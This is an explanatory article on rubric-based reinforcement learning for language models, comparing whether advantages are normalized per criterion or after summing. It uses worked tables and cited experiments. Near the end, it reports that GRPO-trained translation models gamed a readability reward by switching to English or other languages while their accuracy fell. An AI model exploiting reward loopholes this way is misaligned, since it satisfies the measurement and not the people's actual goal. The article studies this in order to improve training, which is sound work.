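# Separate advantages for each rubric criterion versus one summed rubric reward

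## From rubric verdicts to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A program or another model scores the answer, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. No such check exists for most open-ended requests. For example, an answer to a medical question may be accurate but leave out a warning the patient needs, which a single right-or-wrong test would miss.

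For such tasks, developers use rubrics, an idea borrowed from education. A rubric is a list of requirements for a response, called criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality independently, from atomic rubrics, which turn every criterion into a yes-or-no question.

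A rubric yields several grades for each response, but the update needs one number per response, so the grades must be combined. The usual method adds up each response's grades and then compares the responses by their totals. The alternative compares the responses on each criterion separately and then adds up the comparisons.

### Scoring the responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. One criterion, worth nine points, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Training on this prompt starts with the policy writing a group of G responses, which differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025)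 used groups of 16 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions.

A judge, usually another language model, grades every response on every criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to extract a verdict: having the judge write one, reading the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", and training a small classifier on its internal activations. The probabilities give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. But according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident judgments are so close to 0 or 1 that these scores behave much like binary verdicts.

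Each response needs one verdict per criterion, so the number of verdicts grows quickly. The rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues average 10.4 criteria per prompt for general requests and 18.0 for expert science questions, so a group of 16 responses to an expert question would need 288 verdicts on average. Some systems make fewer requests by asking for several verdicts at once. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses the small open model Qwen3-8B as the judge and has it grade one response on up to four criteria at a time.

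The verdicts form a table with G rows, one per response, and K columns, one per criterion. The entry $c_{ik}$ is 1 if response i meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. Each criterion also has a declared weight $w_k$, the importance the designer assigns to it. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items and label each item, then converted the labels to weights: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They phrased the pitfalls so that avoiding the error earns the points. Rezaei and colleagues also allow negative weights, so that meeting certain criteria subtracts points. Both teams then reduce each row to one reward $R_i$, the weighted sum of its verdicts divided by the total weight (for Rezaei and colleagues, the total of the positive weights). The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

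Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, without a verdict on each criterion. This did better overall than their fixed weighted sum. But a single rating can't be normalized criterion by criterion, so the question of whether to normalize before or after summing arises only in systems that keep the separate verdicts.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

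The update follows a formula called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is a sampled response, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. $J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. A small step in the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes $y_i$ more likely. $A_i$ sets the size of that step, and a negative $A_i$ reverses its direction.

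The simplest choice for $A_i$ is the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this version, which is the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. If the rewards in a group run from 0.6 to 0.8, the update pushes up the probability of every response, including the worst, and favors the good ones only by pushing them slightly harder. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 from each reward means that responses scoring above 0.7 are made more likely and those scoring below it less likely.

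The subtraction does not change the expected update. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the short proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The subtraction does lower the variance, so the update from a limited sample lies closer to the true gradient. The reward left after the subtraction is called the advantage.

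A good baseline is close to the reward that an average response to the same prompt would earn. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets this estimate from a critic, a second network that learns to predict reward and is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dates from 2024, when *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 64 responses per question. GRPO drops the critic and takes the baseline from the group:

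$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the G rewards in the group, and every token of response i receives the same $A_i$. The full method also limits how far an update can move the policy, but this limit does not change the advantage.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, whereas the proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the response. This mismatch is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that using the group mean gives the same result as averaging only the other responses, up to a constant factor of G/(G−1).

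### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the mean has a clear justification in the theory. The division is harder to justify, and researchers disagree about it.

If four of eight responses pass under a pass-or-fail reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so dividing the centred rewards of ±0.5 by the standard deviation gives advantages of ±1. If seven pass, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each pass gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the effect as larger advantages for prompts that are almost decided. That is true for the failure, but the seven passes get smaller advantages than responses in the even split. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread. The mean squared advantage is 1 in both groups, whereas without the division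 it would be 0.25 in the even group and 0.11 in the other.

(These figures use the standard deviation with G in the denominator, as Wang and colleagues write it. Some papers use G−1, which shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor.)

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any constant factor in the reward, so under GRPO the scaling by total weight in the two rubric papers has no effect on the advantages. When all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the division is undefined. Such a group contributes no update because it has no reward differences to learn from.

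For a binary reward, the preference for lopsided groups can be written exactly. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO in a large group gives a small improvement in p, the policy's success rate on a prompt, the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 at a success rate of one half and about 10 at 1 percent. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the weight is 1 at every success rate.

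Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, since very easy and very hard questions count for more than they should under the objective. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), keeps the subtraction but drops the division by the standard deviation, so that $A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$. It also removes a separate division by response length. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose similarly under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers. The shorter answers are probably due more to removing the length division than to removing the standard deviation, so this experiment gives little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

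In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. They prove, for a simplified policy and questions with one correct answer, that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its objective curves. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on prompts with low variance, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those steps larger. On two sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the division than without it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no statistically significant difference between the schemes.

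The bias may also be modest in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in training runs with groups of eight, the average multiplier from the division was only about 17 percent larger for a set of hard prompts than for easy ones. The two sets differed more in how often a group produced any update at all, which happened on 2.14 steps per run for the hard prompts and 5.26 for the easy ones.

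According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 does not divide by the group's spread, and Mistral's Magistral divides by the spread across a whole minibatch of prompts instead.

### Two orders of calculation

That dispute concerns how much one prompt should count against another. With several criteria the division also affects how much one criterion counts against another, and then it matters what exactly is in the denominator. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write down both possibilities. In the notation used above they are:

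| | Summed normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Add the weighted verdicts of each response: $R_i = \sum_k w_k c_{ik}$ | Centre and scale each criterion within the group: $z_{ik} = \dfrac{c_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(c_k)}{\mathrm{std}(c_k)}$ |
| Finish | Centre and scale the totals within the group: $A_i = \dfrac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$ | Add the weighted results: $A_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$ |

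The mean and standard deviation of $c_k$ are computed over the G responses, which is one column of the verdict table. If all the verdicts in a column are the same, $z_{ik}$ is set to zero for that column.

Liu and colleagues found that most existing work with several rewards uses summed normalization, and the rubric pipeline of Rezaei and colleagues follows the same steps. Liu and colleagues' own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately and then rescales the advantages over the whole batch. Their argument is about rewards in general. They tested it on components such as correct tool calls, proper format and response length, and a rubric criterion is another such component.

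Subtracting means before or after summing the criteria gives each response the same number, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. The two orders are therefore equivalent under Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread. They differ when the formula also divides, because summed normalization divides once by the spread of the totals, while separate normalization divides each criterion by its own spread.

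A small case makes the choice concrete. Suppose the rubric for the carbon dioxide question has two criteria of equal weight. The first, c1, requires the response to mention that limewater turns milky, and the second, c2, requires it to name the calcium carbonate that forms. The policy writes four responses, A to D, and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Response | c1 | c2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
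| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and C describe what the chemist would see, B names only the product, and D does neither. A, B and C are equal in the last column, although B earned its point on a criterion that no other response met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also objects to adding up points because different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward. Summed normalization uses only the last column, while separate normalization uses the two columns before it. Does that difference matter for what the policy learns, and if so, why?

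## What is lost when criteria are added up first

Under summed normalization, responses A, B and C in the limewater example each get an advantage of +0.58, and D gets −1.73. The update therefore reinforces B as much as A and C, although B met a different criterion.

Normalizing a summed rubric reward can lose two kinds of information, which papers on the subject often treat as one. Adding up the criteria keeps only the total, so it loses the composition of the score, meaning which criteria a response met. Dividing by the standard deviation then loses magnitude, meaning how far apart the totals in a group are, because every group ends up with the same spread whether its responses were one point apart or ten.

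Adding up criteria first can discard much of the information about which ones a response met. Ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow 1,024 patterns of verdicts but only 11 totals, and 252 of the patterns share a total of five. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training image-captioning models, proves that once continuous scores are added, the optimizer cannot distinguish any two sets of scores with the same weighted total. In the paper's example, one response scores 0.20 and 0.85 on two rewards and another scores 0.82 and 0.18. Their strengths are nearly opposite, but their totals are 1.05 and 1.00. A third response that scored 0.5 on both rewards would have the same total as the second.

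### Two responses and two rewards

Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, illustrate the problem with a policy that writes two responses, each scored by two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. A response's total is therefore 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707 (they divide by G−1), so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, both responses are twice as far from the mean, but the standard deviation also doubles, to 1.414, so the advantages are the same.

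The table gives all six possible pairs of totals. "Centring only" subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The last column leaves out GDPO's final rescaling over the batch.

| Totals | Summed normalization | Centring only | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1) or (2,2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0,1) or (1,2) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
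| (0,2) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (−1, 1) | (−1.414, 1.414) |

Liu and colleagues argue that (0,2) should give a stronger signal than (0,1), because the better response satisfied two rewards instead of one. Summed normalization gives both pairs the same advantages. Separate normalization gives them different advantages, but so does centring only. The last column is the centring-only column multiplied by 1.414 in every row. With two responses, a yes-or-no criterion that only one of them meets always has the same standard deviation, so dividing each criterion by it changes only the overall scale. The example therefore demonstrates the loss of magnitude but provides no evidence about composition.

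Three responses are too few to show that summing discards which criteria each response met, because a criterion that one response in three meets has the same spread as one that two in three meet. The limewater group's four responses are enough. Centring their totals without dividing gives A, B and C +0.25 each and D −0.75, so B is still tied with A and C. Skipping the division restores the size of the gaps between totals, but it can't recover which criterion earned a point, because the totals don't record it. Separate normalization ranks B above A and C because only one response met B's criterion while two met the other, and a criterion's spread affects its effective weight.

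Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the gaps within a group in proportion, which the two-response case can't show because it has only one gap. Three responses with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and 1 (again with G−1), so the best response still leads the worst by twice as much as it leads the middle one. The division removes differences in scale between groups, so a prompt whose responses differ by several criteria has no more influence on the policy than a prompt whose responses differ by one.

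### Counting distinct advantages

Liu and colleagues measure how much information each method preserves by counting the different sets of advantages it can produce. They vary the number of responses from 2 to 16 with two rewards, then the number of rewards from 2 to 8 with four responses. In both cases separate normalization produces more sets, and the gap widens as the number grows. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO raises its count only slightly.

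The smallest case in which all three methods differ has four responses and two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards. Summed normalization then produces 7 distinct sets of advantages, centring only produces 10, and separate normalization produces 14. (With two responses the counts are 2, 3 and 3.) The increase from 7 to 10 comes from magnitude and the increase from 10 to 14 from composition.

A method can produce more distinct advantages without teaching the policy more. For example, adding a small random number to every reward would make nearly all advantages distinct but teach the policy nothing. Some of the distinctions that separate normalization adds are also hard to justify. Suppose two of the four responses earn one point each and the other two earn none. If the two successful responses met different criteria, separate normalization gives every response in the group an advantage 15 percent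 larger in size than if both had met the same criterion. Counting distinct advantages includes this difference as preserved information, but the stronger update has no basis in the rubric.

The experiments don't support the count as a guide either. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs, centring only, without the division, gave an average accuracy of 29.26 percent, against 30.18 percent for ordinary GRPO, and the average share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.33 percent to zero. GDPO did better than both on each measure. Centring only and GDPO both have a higher count than ordinary GRPO, but only GDPO had better results. *What Broke & Why* also lists four attempts at normalizing each component separately. None beat a baseline with a single combined reward, though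 technical failures spoiled at least one of them.

*LightningRL* (2026), which trains diffusion language models to be accurate while generating many tokens in parallel, uses a more direct measure called the Collapse Ratio. This is the share of response pairs within a group whose advantages are almost equal, and separate normalization lowered it substantially. The measure is more direct because the policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. But a lower ratio is an improvement only if the responses in those pairs should have had different advantages.

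### The case for adding first

A designer who writes a weighted rubric has stated how the criteria trade off. If two criteria have equal weight, a response that meets only the first gets the same total as one that meets only the second, which means the designer has no preference between them. A method that breaks this tie trains the policy on a preference the designer did not express.

The policy gradient supports this argument. If the goal is to raise the average total, each response's centred total is enough to serve as its advantage, and it doesn't matter which verdicts produced it. The policy can still learn about individual criteria. In the limewater group, summed normalization makes both the observation and the named product more likely relative to D, which has neither. If two responses in another group differed only in whether they named calcium carbonate, that criterion would account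 for the whole difference in their advantages.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, defend the summed reward in a similar way. Their rubrics come from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A judge that sees the source passage scores each answer on 5 to 10 weighted criteria, while the policy sees only the question. They accept that the optimizer receives one number rather than a signal for each criterion, and that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same number. But they argue that the scoring still captures detail, because an answer that leaves out a required element loses exactly that element's weight. The reward also has many more levels than a pass-or-fail check, so it can rank poor, partial and nearly complete answers early in training, when few answers are fully right.

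They add an argument about noise. Suppose the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the error in the weighted average is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

With ten equally weighted criteria, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 10, so the error variance is a tenth of what it would be for one criterion. If one criterion has weight 9 and the other nine have weight 1, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is only 3.6, because the heavy criterion contributes most of the error variance.

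This argument supports adding before normalizing less than it first appears to. Bhattarai and colleagues use it to argue for several criterion scores over one overall rating, but separate normalization also adds up several scores, so it also averages out some of the noise. The averaging helps mainly when responses differ on many criteria at once. With ten equal criteria, the typical error in the average shrinks by a factor of about three, but a true difference on a single criterion shrinks by a factor of ten. Bhattarai and colleagues also note that errors shared across criteria do not average out. For example, a judge that is too generous to long answers on every criterion will still be too generous to them in the total.

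In a single training run with a summed reward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 32 raised its score on held-out rubrics from 26.1 to 71.7 percent. Supervised training on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8 percent. The run was not compared with one that normalized each criterion separately, and the judges used for training and final scoring came from the same model family. The result shows that a model can learn even when the sum discards which criteria each answer met, but it doesn't show whether keeping that information would have helped.

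The argument from the designer's total also supports only adding the criteria, not dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division departs from that total because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that the group size limits this effect for a pass-or-fail reward. In groups of eight, a prompt's weight stays between 1.75 and 2.65. Following the declared total exactly therefore means adding the criteria without dividing. The reasons for keeping the division concern the size and stability of the steps, as in the defence by Ge and colleagues.

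### When a tie would be a mistake

Losing the individual criterion scores matters only if responses in the same training group have tied totals, one of them is better in a way the total doesn't reflect, and the method that separates them favors the better one.

In their summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues give the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one that get identical scores. Few designers would want that tie, which arises because correctness and brevity have equal weight. Doubling the weight of correctness would break it without changing the order of calculation. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can receive a negative advantage when the other components pull its total below the group mean. If correctness and two style rewards each have a weight of one half, a correct answer with poor style earns 0.5 and a wrong answer with good style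 earns 1. Separate normalization ranks that pair the same way. In both examples, the chosen weights don't match what the designer wants.

Changing the weights does not help if the criteria interact. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes criteria contribute independently and linearly. A medical answer that gives a dose but names no drug is useless, yet a sum still awards points for the dose and can give the answer the same score as a more useful one that names the drug without a dose. Separate normalization also ends in a sum, so it cannot make the dose count only when the drug is named.

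Which criteria a response meets also matters if the verdicts are evidence of an underlying quality and the total is only a rough estimate of it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with the quality of the response. The method then estimates the quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts. If the model assumes that the chance of meeting a criterion follows a logistic curve and that all criteria discriminate equally, only the number of criteria met affects the estimate, so responses that meet the same number remain tied. If it assumes a cumulative normal curve instead, which has almost the same shape, the method separates 83.3 percent of such pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3 percent on a science dataset.

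Training with this method produced responses that met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than ordinary GRPO did, on average across four datasets with one run per condition. This is modest evidence that patterns of verdicts contain useful information. It is not evidence for normalizing each criterion separately, because the method accounts for which criteria were met in a single reward per response, before GRPO computes any advantages.

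Other ties come from rounding the judge's scores before any criteria are added. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the correct order of responses by the number of criteria they truly meet, the standard a defender of equal-weight summing would choose. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding the raw scores put 75.30 percent of the groups on one dataset in the correct order. Turning the same scores into yes-or-no verdicts first reduced this to 31.41 percent. The paper notes that binary verdicts produce many ties. Some of these can be between responses that truly meet different numbers of criteria. Finer scores address that problem directly. Normalizing each criterion separately may break such a tie, but it starts from the same rounded verdicts and can't recover the judge's confidence.

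The loss of magnitude matters only if the gap between rewards varies in size from prompt to prompt and a larger gap is a better reason to change the policy. Judge errors make the second condition plausible. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that noisy scores become noisy advantages, especially when the responses to a prompt have nearly identical rewards. Suppose eight responses all meet the same criteria, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on a single criterion. Summed normalization gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same as if it had really missed five criteria that the others met.

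## How a criterion's variance sets its weight in a summed reward

The two criteria in the limewater rubric have equal declared weights but unequal influence on the summed advantage. Across the four responses, the advantage has a correlation of 0.58 with the first criterion (limewater turns milky) and 0.33 with the second (calcium carbonate). Criteria whose verdicts vary more have more influence on a sum, and the verdicts on the first vary more because two responses met it and only one met the second.

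Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Indices such as the Human Development Index add up several measures with published weights. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) compared those weights with each measure's actual influence in six indices, including two university league tables, and found that they often differed greatly.

### Deriving the effective weight

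Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward and the summed advantage. The covariance of criterion k with the total $R = \sum_j w_j c_j$ is the weighted sum of its covariances with every criterion, and its covariance with itself is its variance. Centring and scaling the total does not change its correlation with anything, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(c_k, A) = \frac{w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, c_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R}$$

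Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of criterion k and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total. With every weight equal to 1, this is the paper's Theorem 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the correlation is $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$. The effective weight is then proportional to the declared weight times the standard deviation. The squares of these correlations add up to 1, and each square is that criterion's share of the variance in the advantage.

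Ichihara and colleagues simulate two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and it correlates at 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. The first reward therefore accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the advantage.

Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance, which comes from adding the criteria on their raw scales and not from dividing the total.

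A criterion's weight also depends on its covariance with the other criteria. No response in the limewater group met both criteria, so their covariance is −0.125. This halves the numerator for the first criterion, from 0.25 to 0.125, and cuts the second's by two thirds, from 0.1875 to 0.0625. If a low-variance criterion conflicts strongly enough with a high-variance one, its correlation with the advantage becomes negative, so responses that meet it tend to get lower advantages even though its declared weight is positive.

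The covariance of two rewards is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so correlations with a large-scale reward count for more. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which the advantage responds more to a weak correlation involving the largest-scale reward than to a strong one between the other two. Changing the declared weights can't always correct for this. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of correlations, there is often no set of non-negative weights that gives the components of an index the influence its designers intended.

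### Yes-or-no criteria

If responses meet a yes-or-no criterion with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1−p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the responses meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do. The table compares two uncorrelated criteria of equal declared weight. Half the responses meet the first, and the pass rate of the second varies.

| Pass rate of second criterion | Its standard deviation | Its correlation with the advantage | First criterion's correlation |
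|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 1/16 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1/100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A pass rate of 15/16 gives the same variance as 1/16, so a criterion loses influence both when the policy almost always meets it and when the policy almost never does.

A criterion's variance affects the policy update more than these correlations suggest. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents with rubric rewards, splits the summed gradient into one term per criterion. In each term, the centred verdicts $c_{ik} - p_k$ multiply the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities. The term equals $p_k(1-p_k)$ times the difference between the average gradient of the responses that met the criterion and that of the responses that didn't. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the same product for a single pass-or-fail reward without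 the division. If those differences are similar in size, a criterion with a pass rate of 1/2 has 4.3 times the effect on the update of one with a pass rate of 1/16.

Separate normalization divides each term by the criterion's standard deviation and leaves a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives for GRPO with one reward. This reduces the ratio between the two criteria from 4.3 to 2.1. With separate normalization, the update can therefore still push harder towards one criterion than another even when both correlate equally with the advantage.

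In practice, a criterion's variance is calculated from a small group of responses. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N responses contains both a pass and a failure as $1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$, where p is the pass rate. In groups of eight, this is 99 percent for a pass rate of 1/2 but only 40 percent for 1/16. In the other 60 percent of groups, all eight responses get the same result on the rarer criterion, so it has no influence whether advantages are calculated separately for each criterion or from the summed reward.

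Within a group, though, the imbalance is limited. In a group of eight responses, between one and seven meet an active yes-or-no criterion, so its standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50. One active criterion can therefore count at most 1.5 times as much as another with the same declared weight. In groups of 16, the limit is 2.1. By comparison, the declared weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to Essential and Optional criteria differ by a factor of 3.3. Ratios of 5 or 10 occur only when rewards are on different scales, such as a continuous score next to a yes-or-no verdict.

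The available measurements on rubrics also point to modest differences in spread. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) groups criteria into categories and finds a variance of 0.20 for both instruction following and context awareness, against 0.10 for the combined score, the lowest of all. The larger standard deviation is only 1.4 times the smaller. The paper argues that the combined score's low variance weakens the training signal. Under GRPO that isn't a problem in itself, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread.

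### Equal correlations

MO-GRPO uses separate normalization with equal coefficients and without GDPO's final rescaling over the batch. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the correlation of reward i with the new advantage:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A^{\mathrm{MO}}) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

K is the number of rewards, $Z_i$ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the $Z_i$. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.32 for ten rewards and would be 0.71 for each of the two rewards in the simulation.

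With two rewards, both have the same correlation with the advantage, even if they are correlated with each other. In the limewater group, both correlations are 0.46. With three or more rewards, the correlations can differ. If two of three rewards correlate at 0.5 with each other and not at all with the third, those two each correlate at 0.75 with the advantage and the third at 0.50. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about indices built from standardized measures, where measures that correlate more with the rest contribute more. Ichihara and colleagues' summary that all rewards contribute evenly is therefore exact only in special cases.

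Separate normalization also makes the units of a reward irrelevant, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves its normalized values unchanged. In a raw sum, rescaling one reward can reverse the ranking of two responses. If one response scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two rewards and another scores 0.5 and 0.4, the first has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9. Tripling the scale of the second reward changes the totals to 1.5 and 1.7, so the second response now ranks higher. Normalizing separately is therefore useful for learned reward models, whose scales are often arbitrary, but less so for yes-or-no criteria, which already share a scale.

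Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward. Each of the 50 actions had a hidden value, and three noisy measurements of this value served as rewards, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward was also reduced by a tenth of the first. With a group size of eight and five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which failed to learn the two low-variance rewards or learned them slowly.

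All three rewards favor the same actions on average, so this bandit experiment involves no real conflict between goals. The first reward has the highest variance only because it has the most noise, so the raw sum gives the most weight to its least reliable component. If the learner tries all actions equally often, the hidden value stands out from the noise about seven times as clearly in the normalized sum as in the raw one.

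### Readable translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese, using groups of eight translations and two rewards that can conflict. One was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. For a measure not used in training, they had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. Each cell gives BLEURT, jReadability and the win rate in that comparison.

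| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50.0% | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50.0% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT for all three models. Llama sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether. In one example, its output was in English and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

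The variances help explain this. On the test set, jReadability's standard deviation was 2.2 to 3.4 times BLEURT's, depending on the model and the kind of text. If the ratio is three and the two rewards are uncorrelated, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage is 0.32, so training should still raise BLEURT slowly. But if the correlation between the rewards is below −1/3 at the same ratio, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage is negative and training pushes BLEURT down. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two rewards during MO-GRPO training, though it was far from −1.

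The win rates are harder to interpret. Qwen trained with MO-GRPO had almost the same BLEURT and jReadability scores as the untrained model, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8 percent of the time. Something that neither reward measures must have improved, and giving the two rewards equal influence doesn't explain what it was.

Dr. GRPO and GRPO weight the rewards identically, but Dr. GRPO did less damage in Japanese, probably because its updates were smaller. Both Japanese scores vary by much less than one point, so Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, produces small advantages, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has more effect. In translation into Chinese, the readability score varies by about one point or more, so leaving out the division makes less difference. Llama's win rate there was 33.2 percent with GRPO, 28.3 percent with Dr. GRPO,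 and 71.7 percent with MO-GRPO.

Much of GRPO's shortfall in the Chinese experiment came from a loophole in the reward that let the model write in other languages. About 69 percent of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 percent before training and 5.6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in other languages, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 percent and its win rate rose to 71.5 percent, against 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO. The penalty reduced MO-GRPO's lead in win rate from 38.5 points to 2.5.

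Normalizing within each group may not be essential either. Ichihara and colleagues scaled each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand on older translation data. This also prevented the models from sacrificing accuracy for readability, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing per group, although fixed values can fit badly when texts come from different domains. For rubrics, fixed values would be harder to choose because a criterion's standard deviation depends on its pass rate, which changes across prompts and as the policy learns.

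The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where GRPO raised readability without lowering BLEURT. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BLEURT fell from 0.59 to 0.57 with GRPO and rose to 0.62 with MO-GRPO. With Sarashina, larger groups made the problem worse. Increasing the group size from two to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed.

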